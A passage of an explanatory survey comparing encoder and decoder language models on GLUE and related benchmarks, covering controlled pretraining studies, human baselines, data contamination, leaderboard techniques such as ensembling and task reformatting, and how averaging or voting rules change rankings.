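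Masked-word pretraining generally did better on classification, measured on GLUE's SST-2, MNLI and QQP, and its lead was largest on question answering. On tasks that label each word, such as finding names, next-word pretraining did as well, and at 610 million parameters it was clearly better.

Devlin and colleagues had expected left-to-right models to do worst on word-by-word tasks like these, because each word's representation lacks the context after it. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' models had that context during fine-tuning, and the disadvantage disappeared. Most of the handicap on this kind of task therefore seems to come from how the model processes the test sentences rather than from what it learned to predict in pretraining.

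The ranking also depended on how long the models were trained. Next-word models led on classification and question answering until about step 10,000 of 42,000, or roughly 24 billion tokens, when masked-word models overtook them. Next-word models learn from every token, which may explain their faster start.

The two objectives also work well together. Models trained to predict next words for the first quarter of training and masked words for the rest reliably beat models trained on masked words alone. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) reports that existing French and English encoders also improved after a period of next-word training followed by a return to masked words.

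In *GPT or BERT*, Charpentier and Samuel (2024) trained one network to predict both masked words and next words. They shifted the masked-word predictions by one position to line up with the next-word predictions, and the resulting model can work as either an encoder or a decoder. It won both main tracks of that year's BabyLM challenge, a competition to train models on small fixed collections of text. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) concludes that combining the two objectives clearly beat using either alone. For models like these, comparing encoder with decoder means comparing two ways of using the same weights.

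### Matched pairs at larger scale

In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) built the Ettin models, pairs of encoders and decoders with between 17 million and 1 billion parameters. The two models in each pair have the same layers, training data and training schedule, and differ only in their objective and attention. They trained most of the models on about 2 trillion tokens and the largest pair on a third of that.

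Both models in each pair were tested on MNLI, the search benchmark MS MARCO, and ten tasks of the kind usually given to decoders. These ten include HellaSwag and ARC, a set of school science questions. The MS MARCO score measures how high the model ranks the right passage.

| Task | 150 million: encoder, decoder | 400 million: encoder, decoder | 1 billion: encoder, decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 89.2, 85.6 | 91.3, 88.2 | 91.8, 89.9 |
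| MS MARCO | 40.0, 37.7 | 42.2, 39.9 | 43.4, 41.7 |
| HellaSwag | 36.5, 40.3 | 46.8, 54.3 | 52.3, 62.9 |
| ARC | 32.5, 28.6 | 35.6, 33.6 | 37.3, 39.7 |
| Average of the ten decoder-style tasks | 42.9, 46.2 | 48.2, 53.1 | 50.7, 59.0 |

Encoders outperform decoders on MNLI and MS MARCO at every size, and the 400-million-parameter encoder beats the billion-parameter decoder on MNLI. Decoders do better on HellaSwag, by a margin that grows with size. On ARC, the encoder does better at smaller sizes and the decoder does better at a billion parameters.

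Weller and colleagues fine-tuned the models for MNLI and MS MARCO, but tested them on the ten other tasks with no training and no examples. To make an encoder produce text, they put three mask markers at the end of the input and had the model fill in the first one repeatedly. Nothing in the encoders' pretraining resembled this, so part of the 10.6-point gap on HellaSwag may come from the workaround. HellaSwag's creators, by contrast, had fine-tuned BERT on the task.

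Weller and colleagues ran the rest of GLUE, apart from WNLI, on the encoders only, and ran neither kind of model on SWAG. They made this choice because the encoder tasks need fine-tuning and take much longer to run. The largest encoder averaged 91.6 on GLUE's development sets, but there is no decoder average to compare it with. So even a suite built for this comparison can't show how far apart matched encoders and decoders are on GLUE as a whole.

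The group also tried converting each kind of model into the other by training it on the opposite objective for about 50 billion more tokens (fewer for the largest pair). The 400-million-parameter decoder didn't improve on MNLI. It scored 88.2 before the extra training and 87.6 after, compared with 91.3 for the encoder. This seems to contradict Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, who found that masked-word training on top of a next-word model worked better than masked-word training throughout. Weller and colleagues think the earlier result reflects the small amount of pretraining in that study, since next-word models learn faster at first. The longest masked-word extension that Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tried was also about 50 billion tokens, but it followed 100 billion tokens of pretraining, compared with about 2 trillion for Weller and colleagues.

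After being converted into a decoder, the billion-parameter encoder scored 37.0 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, while the model trained as a decoder throughout scored 27.0. The converted model did worse on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, scoring 18.9 against 32.0.

### A matched test against a heavily pretrained decoder

Much more pretraining can outweigh a difference in architecture. Okada, Sugimoto and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Decoder-Based Sentence Embeddings Strong?*, trained encoders and decoders from scratch in Japanese and English, with 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters. The models of each size shared a tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens) and training data, and trained on the same number of tokens, either 10 or 20 billion. They then added a same-size decoder that had already trained on about 10 trillion tokens.

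The main tests concern sentence embeddings, which represent each sentence as a single vector so that sentences with similar meanings lie close together. Search engines use them to find relevant text. On 37 English tasks, the billion-parameter encoder averaged 54.8, the matched decoder 52.9, and the heavily pretrained decoder 57.6. The order was the same for the smaller English models and for both sizes in Japanese.

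Before the embedding training, Okada and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on several language tasks, three of which belong to GLUE. The table gives the English scores for the billion-parameter models.

| Model | Pretraining tokens | STS-B (Spearman) | MNLI | CoLA (Matthews) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 20 billion | 84.0 | 82.1 | 49.3 |
| Decoder | 20 billion | 76.2 | 75.4 | 22.3 |
| Heavily pretrained decoder | About 10 trillion | 90.2 | 87.6 | 52.9 |

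The encoder beats the matched decoder by 6.7 points on MNLI, and the decoder with 500 times as much pretraining beats the encoder by 5.5. Comparing only the first and last rows would therefore suggest that decoders are better at GLUE tasks, even though the encoder does better in the matched pair. The choice of text seems to matter as well as the amount, since in the embedding tests a decoder pretrained on 100 billion tokens did about as well as one pretrained on 18 trillion.

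The match was imperfect because the encoder followed the ModernBERT design and the decoder followed Llama, which differ in how their layers compute attention as well as in direction. Okada and colleagues therefore tried two more decoder designs at 0.5 billion parameters, each with its own tokenizer. None of the three decoders beat the encoder, but their CoLA scores were 0.3, 21.0 and −2.9, so the choice of decoder alone could change a score by more than 20 points at this small scale.

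Okada and colleagues' results also conflict with the early lead for next-word training that Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found. On the embedding tasks, their encoder was ahead at 25%, 50% and 100% of the planned pretraining, though its lead shrank from 2.1 to 1.5 points. Both groups pretrained their models on English educational web pages and let decoders read in both directions for these tests. The model designs and final tasks differed, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

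### What must be held equal

In these comparisons, "architecture" covers at least two choices: what the model predicts in pretraining and which words it can use when it does the task.

| | Reads both ways on the task | Reads left to right on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on masked words | BERT | Not tested in these studies |
| Pretrained on next words | Gemma Encoder, and Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' next-word models | GPT, the left-to-right version of BERT |

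BERT and GPT differ in both reading direction and pretraining objective, so the gap between their scores mixes the effects of both. Isolating the effect of one requires comparing two models that match on the other. Both models must also include the next-sentence task, or both must omit it.

The models also need the same number of parameters, the same layer design and the same text. BERT predicts only 15% of its tokens, so over a billion tokens it makes 150 million predictions, while a next-word model makes about a billion. Equalising the predictions would mean giving BERT more text, so the two models can't be matched on both. Comparing scores at several lengths of training is more informative than comparing them at one, because a ranking that changes between 20 billion and 100 billion tokens depends on the amount of training as much as on the architecture.

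A fair comparison fine-tunes both models with equal effort, trying the same range of learning rates for each and repeating the runs because scores vary between them. A single fixed learning rate may be unfair, because Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found next-word models less sensitive to learning rate than masked-word models. Each model should also produce its answer in a way that suits its architecture, such as from the last token for a left-to-right model. Neither model should have been used to write or filter the test.

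Even with these controls, the result applies to one task at one scale. Across the controlled studies, the encoder's lead on MNLI ranges from 1.8 points in the BERT ablation to 7.2 points for Okada and colleagues' smaller English models. But on HellaSwag, the Ettin decoders lead at every size.

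## When did GLUE stop separating strong models?

GLUE gradually stopped separating the strongest models between mid-2019 and the start of 2022. The top score rose by 18.4 points in the first 15 months after the benchmark's release and by only 2.9 points in the next 30. It passed an estimate of human performance after about 14 months. Small models still differ widely on GLUE, so papers on encoders continue to report it.

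### The record score from 2018 to 2022

| Date | Leading system | GLUE score |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | BiLSTM with attention and ELMo, shared network | 70.0 |
| October 2018 | BERT-Large | 80.5 |
| 24 May 2019 | MT-DNN | 83.9 |
| 6 June 2019 | MT-DNN, improved version | 87.6 |
| Early July 2019 | XLNet | 88.4 |
| January 2021 | DeBERTa | 90.8 |
| 1 January 2022 | Vega v1 | 91.3 |

The human estimate on GLUE is 87.1. Microsoft announced that MT-DNN, its variant of BERT, had passed that figure on 6 June 2019, mainly because of a new method for WNLI. A month later XLNet was 1.3 points above the human estimate.

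By the start of 2022, the top GLUE scores were very close together. *Bag of Tricks for Effective Language Model Pretraining and Downstream Adaptation* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2023) lists nine systems from the leaderboard at that time. The lowest, T5, scored 90.3, and the highest, the paper's own Vega v1, scored one point more. The first phase of Vega v1's pretraining took about 20 days on 320 graphics processors. On each of the nine tasks, at least one of the listed systems had matched or beaten the human score.

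### How Nangia and Bowman estimated human performance

To estimate how much room for progress GLUE had left, Nangia and Bowman hired crowd workers with no special expertise. The workers first read short instructions for a task and labelled 20 random examples from its development set. Those who got fewer than 65% right could not continue. Nangia and Bowman set this threshold low because workers could look up the correct answers and change their own, so the training stage couldn't serve as a strict test.

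The main stage used 500 random examples from each test set, or 145 for WNLI. Five workers labelled each example, and the majority label counted as the human answer. About 2% of the MNLI examples ended in a tie, which Nangia and Bowman settled by choosing the label more common in the development set. For STS-B, they averaged the five ratings. The leaderboard can't score part of a test set, so they sent the answers privately to GLUE's organisers.

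Nangia and Bowman call their estimate of human performance on GLUE conservative, and the CoLA scores support this. Their crowdworkers scored a Matthews correlation of 66.4, while the linguistics PhD students in the original CoLA study scored 71.3. Using the students' score would raise the human average from 87.1 to 87.6, which was MT-DNN's score when it passed the human estimate.

### Where people lost to BERT

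The workers beat BERT-Large on six tasks and lost on MRPC, QQP and QNLI. The table gives accuracy on those three and, for contrast, on MNLI's matched section.

| | MRPC | QQP | QNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.8 | 80.4 | 91.2 | 92.0 |
| BERT-Large | 85.4 | 89.3 | 92.7 | 86.7 |
| People, where all five votes agreed | 90.2 | 89.4 | 95.1 | 98.5 |
| BERT-Large, same examples | 88.9 | 92.5 | 93.6 | 96.4 |
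| BERT-Large, at most 5,000 training examples | 85.4 | 82.2 | 89.2 | 76.4 |
| BERT-Large, at most 1,000 | 78.5 | 77.8 | 86.6 | 66.5 |
| BERT-Large, at most 500 | 74.0 | 75.4 | 85.7 | 61.8 |

Human workers trailed BERT most clearly on QQP. Nangia and Bowman could not write short instructions that matched its labels, and they had no access to the material its creators had used. BERT could learn the labelling habits from 364,000 examples, whereas the workers had 20.

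To test this explanation, they looked only at examples on which all five workers agreed. Unclear instructions and difficult examples both cause disagreement, but only difficult examples should lower the accuracy of a model trained on the labels. On QQP, people's accuracy was 9.0 points higher on this subset than on the full sample, while BERT's was only 3.2 points higher than on the whole test set. On MRPC, the gains were 9.4 and 3.5 points. Both results fit the explanation that poor instructions held people back. Within the subset, people beat BERT on MRPC and QNLI, but BERT still led on QQP. The subset favours people, however, because five people who agree are usually right.

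The bottom rows show which tasks BERT did worse on with fewer training examples. With at most 1,000 examples, it scored below people on MRPC and QQP, and with at most 500, its MNLI accuracy dropped by 25 points. Its performance declined least on QNLI. Nangia and Bowman suggest that this is partly because QNLI's sentences come from Wikipedia, which was also part of BERT's pretraining text.

### Objections to human baselines

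In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) argue that human baselines like GLUE's can't support claims of superhuman language understanding. By then, 22 systems ranked above the human baseline on GLUE. The paper's detailed criticism concerns SuperGLUE and SQuAD, but SuperGLUE takes its human score for RTE from Nangia and Bowman's GLUE estimates.

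People answered only a random sample of the questions that systems answered, which makes the human scores less precise but doesn't favour either side. On RTE, they labelled 500 of the 3,000 test examples, and on BoolQ, a SuperGLUE task, only 100 of more than 3,000. With 500 examples, an accuracy of 92% has a margin of error of about 2.4 points.

SuperGLUE's human scores also come from different methods and pay rates. Workers on one task earned $3.60 an hour and workers on several others earned $23.75, while for some tasks the rate is unknown. Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay led to careless answers. These differences matter less for GLUE, where Nangia and Bowman used one procedure throughout and paid an average of $17 an hour for the main stage.

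Their criticism of the labels is more serious for GLUE. In one BoolQ question, the passage says that shower gel is an acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the official answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel is yes. A person who reads the passage correctly gets this question wrong, while a system may have learned patterns in the data that lead to the official answer. On GLUE, MRPC and QQP account for nearly two-thirds of Vega v1's 4.2-point lead over people. These are the two tasks on which Nangia and Bowman blamed imprecise instructions, so much of the lead may come from matching the labels' conventions rather than from better understanding.

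Declerck and colleagues don't conclude that people are better than the systems, because the evidence can't establish that either. They recommend training and paying annotators better, publishing every annotator's answers, and refreshing test sets periodically.

### The diagnostic set

By mid-2019, the leading systems had matched people on the GLUE score but were still far behind them on GLUE's hand-written diagnostic set. *SuperGLUE* puts the best system's R₃ on that set at 0.42, compared with 0.28 at launch and 0.80 for people, which means systems had closed only about a quarter of the gap.

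Models had improved on double negation but still scored at or below chance on some other types of sentence. The worst included sentences with "or" and those in which a word such as "no" reverses the direction of an inference. A score below chance suggests that models had learned a rule that gives the wrong answer in these cases.

The 0.80 came from experts, but crowd workers hired for SuperGLUE did about as well, with a Matthews correlation of 0.77 on a two-label version of the set. Later systems came close, including PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, which reached 0.73 on the same version.

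### SuperGLUE's eight tasks

SuperGLUE's creators released it in 2019 because models had little room left to improve on GLUE. They asked researchers to propose tasks, received about 30 proposals, and dropped those that were too easy for BERT or too hard for people without long training. They kept two GLUE tasks, RTE and the Winograd puzzles used to make WNLI.

The table gives scores for people, the strongest baseline of 2019 and the leader in late 2022. The baseline, BERT++, is BERT-Large with extra training on related data for some tasks, such as SWAG data for COPA. CB, MultiRC and ReCoRD each have two metrics, and the table shows one.

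| Task | What the system does | Training examples | People | BERT++ | Vega v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Answers a yes-or-no question about a passage | 9,427 | 89.0 | 79.0 | 90.5 |
| CB | Judges whether a text commits its writer to a claim | 250 | 95.8 | 84.7 | 98.6 |
| COPA | Picks the likelier cause or effect of an event | 400 | 100.0 | 73.8 | 99.4 |
| MultiRC | Marks each proposed answer to a question as true or false | 5,100 | 81.8 | 70.0 | 88.2 |
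| ReCoRD | Fills a blank with a name from a news article | 101,000 | 91.7 | 72.0 | 94.4 |
| RTE | Two-way natural language inference | 2,500 | 93.6 | 79.0 | 96.0 |
| WiC | Decides whether a word has the same sense in two texts | 6,000 | 80.0 | 69.5 | 77.4 |
| WSC | Decides whether a pronoun refers to a given noun | 554 | 100.0 | 64.3 | 98.6 |

On SuperGLUE, BERT++ averaged 71.5 and people averaged 89.8. SuperGLUE's creators expected the gaps to be hard to close, especially the 35 points on WSC, but systems closed nearly all of them in 20 months. According to Microsoft's timeline of its language models, DeBERTa became the first to pass the human average in January 2021. A single DeBERTa model scored 89.9, and an ensemble, which combines several trained copies, scored 90.3.

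Part of the reason may be that the creators chose tasks that were hard for a BERT baseline, and these need not be hard for a larger model with a different design. By late 2022, Vega v2 got only two of WSC's 146 test examples wrong. People kept a clear lead only on WiC, where the top five systems scored between 77.1 and 77.7.

The average that determined a model's rank also excluded the diagnostic tests. Vega v2 led the leaderboard while scoring −0.4 out of a perfect 100 on the two-label diagnostic set, no better than chance. It also got a perfect score on a test of gender bias, but a system can do that by always giving the same answer. These results may mean that its developers submitted placeholder answers to the diagnostics.

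### Which datasets still separated strong models?

A benchmark can lie above or below the human score and still fail to distinguish one strong model from another. Vania, Htut and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory*, measured this ability to distinguish directly. Item response theory is a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together. It gives the probability that model i answers question j correctly as

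p = γⱼ + (1 − γⱼ) / (1 + exp(−αⱼ(θᵢ − βⱼ))).

Here θᵢ is the model's ability, βⱼ is the question's difficulty, and γⱼ is the chance that even a very weak model gets it right. The discrimination αⱼ sets how steeply the probability of a correct answer rises with ability. The table shows two invented questions with α = 2 and γ = 0.25, answered by two strong models.

| Question | Model with ability 1.5 | Model with ability 2.0 | Difference |
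|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (β = −1) | 99.5% | 99.8% | 0.3 points |
| Hard (β = 2) | 45.2% | 62.5% | 17.3 points |

The easy question gives almost no information about which model is better, because both models are on the flat upper part of its curve. Vania and colleagues therefore scored each question by the slope of its curve at the best model's ability, a measure they call locally estimated headroom.

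"Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory" applied item response theory to 29 English datasets and 18 Transformer models. Twelve of the models were small and weak, because the method works poorly when every model is strong. Saving each model at five stages of training gave 90 sets of answers. Quoref (which tests whether a system can follow references through a paragraph), HellaSwag and MC-TACO (common sense about time) had the most room for improvement. SNLI, MNLI and CommitmentBank, the source of SuperGLUE's CB, were largely saturated.

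A dataset's headroom, meaning its power to separate strong models, was only weakly correlated with the gap between models and people (0.21 across the 22 datasets with human scores). On CommitmentBank, for example, RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT, scored 5.3 points below people, yet the dataset had little headroom. The CommitmentBank result is weak evidence, because the study used only 28 test examples from that dataset.

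The study gives limited evidence about GLUE because Vania and colleagues included only two of its tasks, MNLI and RTE, and left out any dataset on which the best model beat people by more than three points. The headroom scores hardly changed when they refitted the method without the four strongest models (the correlation was 0.955), so the ranking of datasets probably didn't depend on which models were best in 2021.

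### The leaderboards since 2022

The latest publicised change at the top of GLUE appears to be from October 2022, when Microsoft announced that T-ULRv6, a multilingual model with 4.6 billion parameters, had taken first place. On SuperGLUE, the last leaders were Google's ST-MoE-32B with 91.2 and Vega v2 with 91.3. CodeSOTA's *GLUE & SuperGLUE*, an unofficial tracker, lists no significant new SuperGLUE entries after late 2022 and notes that developers of the leading chatbots don't submit their models.

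Later benchmarks have also stopped separating strong models. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* reports that several leading models have scored above 90 on MMLU, and that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no published score on it. Their developers report results on harder tests instead.

GLUE is still useful to people who build encoders, though it shows much less progress among large encoders than among small ones. Search engines and classifiers still use encoders, and BERT-Base had 90 million downloads from Hugging Face in March 2025. Weller and colleagues copied the evaluation setup of ModernBERT, an earlier encoder, so that they could compare their Ettin models with it on equal terms. Across their encoders and the older ones, the average over eight GLUE tasks ranged from 76.4 for BERT-mini to 91.6 for the billion-parameter Ettin. The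 Ettin model similar in size to BERT-Base scored 4.2 points higher (88.9 against 84.7), but increasing the Ettin models from 400 million to a billion parameters added only 0.8 points.

Single GLUE tasks such as MNLI and CoLA also helped to tell matched models apart in the controlled comparisons of 2025 and 2026.

### GLUE's text in pretraining data

Another reason for caution about recent GLUE scores is contamination, which occurs when a model's pretraining text includes benchmark examples. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, searched C4, the web text used to pretrain T5, for GLUE's test inputs and counted exact matches, ignoring capitalization and punctuation.

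| Test input | Found in C4 |
|---|---|
| QNLI, sentences | 53.6% |
| STS-B, first and second sentences | 18.3%, 18.6% |
| MNLI, premises and hypotheses | 15.2%, 14.2% |
| CoLA | 14.4% |
| SST-2 | 11.0% |
| RTE, first and second sentences | 6.0%, 10.8% |
| WNLI, first and second sentences | 4.8%, 2.1% |
| MRPC, first and second sentences | 2.7%, 2.7% |
| QNLI, questions | 1.8% |

These figures cover inputs without their labels. Pretraining on a Wikipedia sentence gives a model some help with its wording, but doesn't show whether the sentence answers the question in QNLI. Only 1.8% of QNLI's questions were in C4. Dodge and colleagues found no case where an online copy of a dataset had put both inputs and labels into C4. They warn that even unlabelled overlap could make few-shot tests misleading, where a model has little other training on the task.

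*What's In My Big Data?* (2023) used a stricter test, which required every part of an example to appear in the same document. It found 15 of 82 datasets in at least one of four large text collections, including RTE and three other SuperGLUE tasks. Every COPA test example was in RedPajama, an open collection of pretraining text. The paper concludes that such benchmarks cannot be used to fairly evaluate models trained on those collections. RTE is the more worrying case for GLUE, because its test labels were public before GLUE existed and could have been copied along with the sentences.

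Looser definitions of contamination give higher figures. *GLaM* (2021), which describes a Google model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens, counts an example as contaminated if any run of words of a set length also appears in the pretraining text. By that rule, 157 of 273 examples from the original Winograd Schema Challenge were contaminated, but a shared phrase is much weaker evidence of contamination than a copied question. The *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (2024) collects 432 reported cases, 317 of them involving test sets. It counts any contamination above 0%, so the number of reports can't show how much any score rose.

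None of these counts measures the effect in GLUE points. Leaked answers are least likely on the four tasks whose test labels were never public.

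## What goes into a leaderboard score besides the pretrained model?

A GLUE leaderboard score measures a whole submission, and the pretrained model is only one part of that. Entrants also trained on extra labelled data, combined several copies of a model and changed how they posed some tasks. The rule for averaging the nine results also affects the ranking. In mid-2019, several of these choices changed the GLUE score by more than the gap between the top two systems.

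### Training on a related task first

Phang, Févry and Bowman (2018), in *Sentence Encoders on STILTs*, measured the effect of extra labelled data while keeping the pretrained models the same. Before fine-tuning BERT-Large on a GLUE task, they trained it on another task with plenty of examples. They tried MNLI, SNLI, QQP and a task of telling real sentences from fake ones, which used 600,000 sentences from books, half of them altered by swapping words. For each GLUE task they kept whichever option did best on the development set, including no extra training. They did the same with GPT and ELMo.

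| Model | GLUE score | GLUE score with extra training | RTE | RTE with extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | 80.4 | 81.8 | 70.1 | 80.1 |
| GPT | 74.1 | 76.9 | 56.0 | 69.1 |
| ELMo | 62.2 | 65.9 | 52.3 | 54.4 |

BERT's average score is 6.3 points higher than GPT's when neither model has extra training, but only 3.5 points higher when GPT alone has it. These averages use QNLI's first release, so they don't quite match the leaderboard's.

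RTE accounts for 1.1 of BERT's 1.4-point gain. RTE has little training data, and MNLI supplies many examples of nearly the same task. On CoLA, however, extra training lowered BERT's development score from 62.1 to 59.8 with MNLI and to 52.4 with the fake sentences, so Phang and colleagues used no extra task there. BERT's CoLA test score still rose from 60.5 to 62.1, probably because they fine-tuned the model 20 times on each small dataset and kept the run with the best development score.

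MT-DNN, which led the GLUE leaderboard in May 2019, got a similar benefit by fine-tuning BERT on all of GLUE's sentence-pair tasks together. Nangia and Bowman suggest that this let its RTE classifier learn from MNLI's examples. MT-DNN scored 85.1 on RTE, 15 points above BERT-Large, and that difference accounts for 1.7 points of its 3.4-point lead in overall GLUE score.

### Ensembles

The copies in an ensemble make somewhat different mistakes, so their majority answer is usually better than any single copy's. If three copies each answered 80% of questions correctly and their mistakes were unrelated, at least two would be right on 89.6% of questions (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). Real copies share many mistakes, so the gain is much smaller. DeBERTa's ensemble scored 0.4 points higher than the single model on SuperGLUE.

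*RoBERTa* (2019), which introduced a retrained version of BERT, reports results with and without these additions. For each task's development set, it gives the median of five runs, each fine-tuning a single model on that task alone. For the leaderboard, RoBERTa's developers combined five to seven models per task, or at least 45 models across the nine tasks. They also started the models for RTE, STS-B and MRPC from a copy of RoBERTa already trained on MNLI. The paper says the submission depends only on single-task fine-tuning, but those three tasks also used MNLI's labelled data.

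RoBERTa's submission scored 88.5 and XLNet's scored 88.4, but a 0.1-point difference between two ensembles is weak evidence about their pretraining. The development results are better evidence because they compare RoBERTa with BERT-Large, which has the same architecture and pretraining objective. RoBERTa, which was trained for longer on more than ten times as much text, scored 90.2 on MNLI, against 86.6 for BERT-Large.

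### QNLI as a ranking task

Each question-sentence pair in GLUE's QNLI task is a separate example, but MT-DNN, XLNet and RoBERTa compared the candidate sentences for each question and marked only the best one as containing the answer.

Suppose a model is given the invented question "In what year did the bridge open?" and two sentences. It assigns a 42% probability of containing the answer to "Trains first crossed it in 1890" and 31% to "The bridge did open to great excitement." If it judges each sentence separately, it answers "no" twice because both probabilities are below 50%, and it gets one wrong. If it ranks the sentences and answers "yes" only for the more probable one, it gets both right with the same probabilities.

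*RoBERTa* acknowledges that ranking "significantly simplifies the task" and makes the results not directly comparable with BERT's. It therefore also reports the model's development-set score on the original task, which is 94.7 against 92.3 for BERT-Large, a lead of 2.4 points. On the leaderboard the scores are 98.9 and 92.7, a lead of 6.2 points, to which ranking and ensembling also contribute.

### How much one task can move the average

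WNLI has the largest effect of any task. Early systems scored 65.1% by always giving the commonest answer. Then several groups used rules of thumb to create extra training examples, a method called data augmentation, and *SuperGLUE* reports that accuracy rose to 90.4%. That is 37 more right answers out of 146, and it adds

(90.4 − 65.1) / 9 = 2.8

points to the GLUE score. XLNet's 88.4 includes this gain. With the constant answer on WNLI it would have scored 85.6, which is 1.5 points below the human estimate of 87.1 instead of 1.3 above it. MT-DNN's score rose by 3.7 points between 24 May and 6 June 2019, and WNLI contributed 2.7 of them.

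RoBERTa's developers changed the format of WNLI as well. They found GLUE's sentence pairs hard to work with, so they used SuperGLUE's version, which marks the pronoun and the noun it refers to. A program picked out other nouns in the sentence as wrong answers, and the model learned to score the right noun above them. This method could use only the training examples labelled as entailment, which were fewer than half. Models did get better at resolving WNLI's pronouns, but the improvement came from new training data and a new format, so it can't be credited to pretraining.

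WNLI scores could also make it hard to see how close systems were to people on the other tasks. The table compares the scores of Nangia and Bowman's crowd workers with MT-DNN's in May 2019, before its WNLI score improved. Where a task has two metrics, the entry is their mean.

| Task | People | MT-DNN | People's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 66.4 | 65.4 | 1.0 |
| SST-2 | 97.8 | 95.6 | 2.2 |
| MRPC | 83.55 | 89.65 | −6.1 |
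| STS-B | 92.65 | 89.25 | 3.4 |
| QQP | 69.95 | 81.15 | −11.2 |
| MNLI | 92.4 | 87.65 | 4.75 |
| QNLI | 91.2 | 95.8 | −4.6 |
| RTE | 93.6 | 85.1 | 8.5 |
| WNLI | 95.9 | 65.1 | 30.8 |
| Average of nine | 87.1 | 83.9 | 3.2 |
| Average without WNLI | 85.9 | 86.2 | −0.3 |

People scored 3.2 points higher than MT-DNN on average across all nine GLUE tasks, but MT-DNN was slightly ahead when WNLI was left out. Even that lead is doubtful, because MT-DNN was tested on a revised version of QNLI, on which BERT-Large scored 1.6 points higher than on the version people took. Subtracting 1.6 from MT-DNN's QNLI score cuts its lead to less than 0.1, which is effectively a tie.

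### Why averaging accuracy, F1 and correlations is arbitrary

The GLUE average counts a point of accuracy, F1 or Matthews correlation equally, though nothing about the metrics justifies this. The table compares the two invented CoLA systems from earlier, one that accepts every sentence and one that judges 78% of them correctly. It gives the second system's advantage under three metrics and how much that advantage would add to the GLUE score.

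| Metric for CoLA | Advantage on the task | Effect on the GLUE score |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.8 | 0.3 |
| Accuracy | 8.0 | 0.9 |
| Matthews correlation | 44.2 | 4.9 |

The answers are identical in every row. The Matthews correlation is the best of the three metrics for judging grammar, but that doesn't mean its values are on the right scale to add to eight other scores.

Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022), in *What are the best systems?*, show how a metric with a wide range can decide an average. In their invented example, three systems take six tests on which lower scores are better. System A has the best total, 16.72, and system C the worst, 20.23, even though C comes first on three tests and A on only two. A's total is lower because scores on one test run from 10 to 15, while no score on the others is above 5. Adding up each system's ranks instead puts C ahead of A, with 11 to A's 13.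 They add that rescaling the metrics would still not account for differences in difficulty between tasks.

The choice of tasks matters as much as the choice of metrics. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) re-ranked 55 models using only some of SuperGLUE's eight tasks. Across the 70 possible sets of four tasks, six different models came first. Many of these models differed only in details such as their activation functions (the simple formulas applied inside each layer), so their scores were probably close and easy to reorder. Dehghani and colleagues also point out that most GLUE tasks involve matching two texts, which favours models that can read both together.

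### Medians, pairwise comparison and voting

*Better than Average* (Peyrard, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) compares three ways of combining a system's scores on individual test questions. The mean is the usual one. The median is the middle score, so a few extreme results can't move it much. Pairwise comparison counts how often one system beats another on the same question. The three methods can rank systems differently, as in this invented test with five questions.

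| System | Scores on questions 1 to 5 | Mean | Median | Questions won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 60 | 60 | 1 |
| B | 30, 50, 70, 90, 10 | 50 | 50 | 4 |

For more than two systems, Peyrard and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a strength λ such that

P(A scores higher than B) = λ_A / (λ_A + λ_B).

With only two systems, the strengths are just the numbers of wins, so here B beats A with probability 4/5.

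Peyrard and colleagues applied the mean, the median and the Bradley–Terry model to 296 sets of results from translation, summarisation, image captioning and dialogue. The best system by the mean differed from the best by the median in 18% of cases, and from the best by Bradley–Terry in 40%. However, the mean and Bradley–Terry ordered only 9% of pairs of systems differently. Peyrard and colleagues recommend Bradley–Terry, but they acknowledge that under it, a system that is slightly worse on many easy questions and much better on a few hard ones will lose. They respond that a test set should contain more hard questions if those matter more.

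These results don't carry over directly to GLUE. On most of its tasks an answer is either right or wrong, so the system that wins more questions in a pairwise comparison also has the higher accuracy. The median doesn't help either, because it is "right" for every system that answers more than half the questions correctly. On GLUE these methods are useful only for combining the nine task scores. They give the following results when applied to the scores of people and MT-DNN.

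| Method | All nine tasks: people, MT-DNN | Without WNLI: people, MT-DNN |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.1, 83.9 | 85.9, 86.2 |
| Median | 92.4, 87.7 | 91.8, 88.5 |
| Tasks won | 6, 3 | 5, 3 |

Removing WNLI changes whether people or MT-DNN have the higher mean score. People win more tasks with or without WNLI, but MT-DNN's large lead on QQP raises its mean considerably.

*Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) applied several voting rules to the 30-entry GLUE leaderboard, treating each task as a voter that ranks the systems. The plurality rule counts the tasks on which a system ranks first. The Borda rule gives a system one point for every rival below it on each task. The Copeland rule scores a system by the number of rivals it beats on most tasks minus the number that beat it on most tasks.

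The system with the highest average stayed first under all of these rules, but the order below it changed. The human baseline rose by as many as 13 places, to second under the plurality rule, because people still scored best on tasks such as RTE and MNLI. On SuperGLUE, people ranked first under the plurality and Copeland rules. The claim that systems had overtaken people by 2022 therefore depends partly on ranking by the mean.

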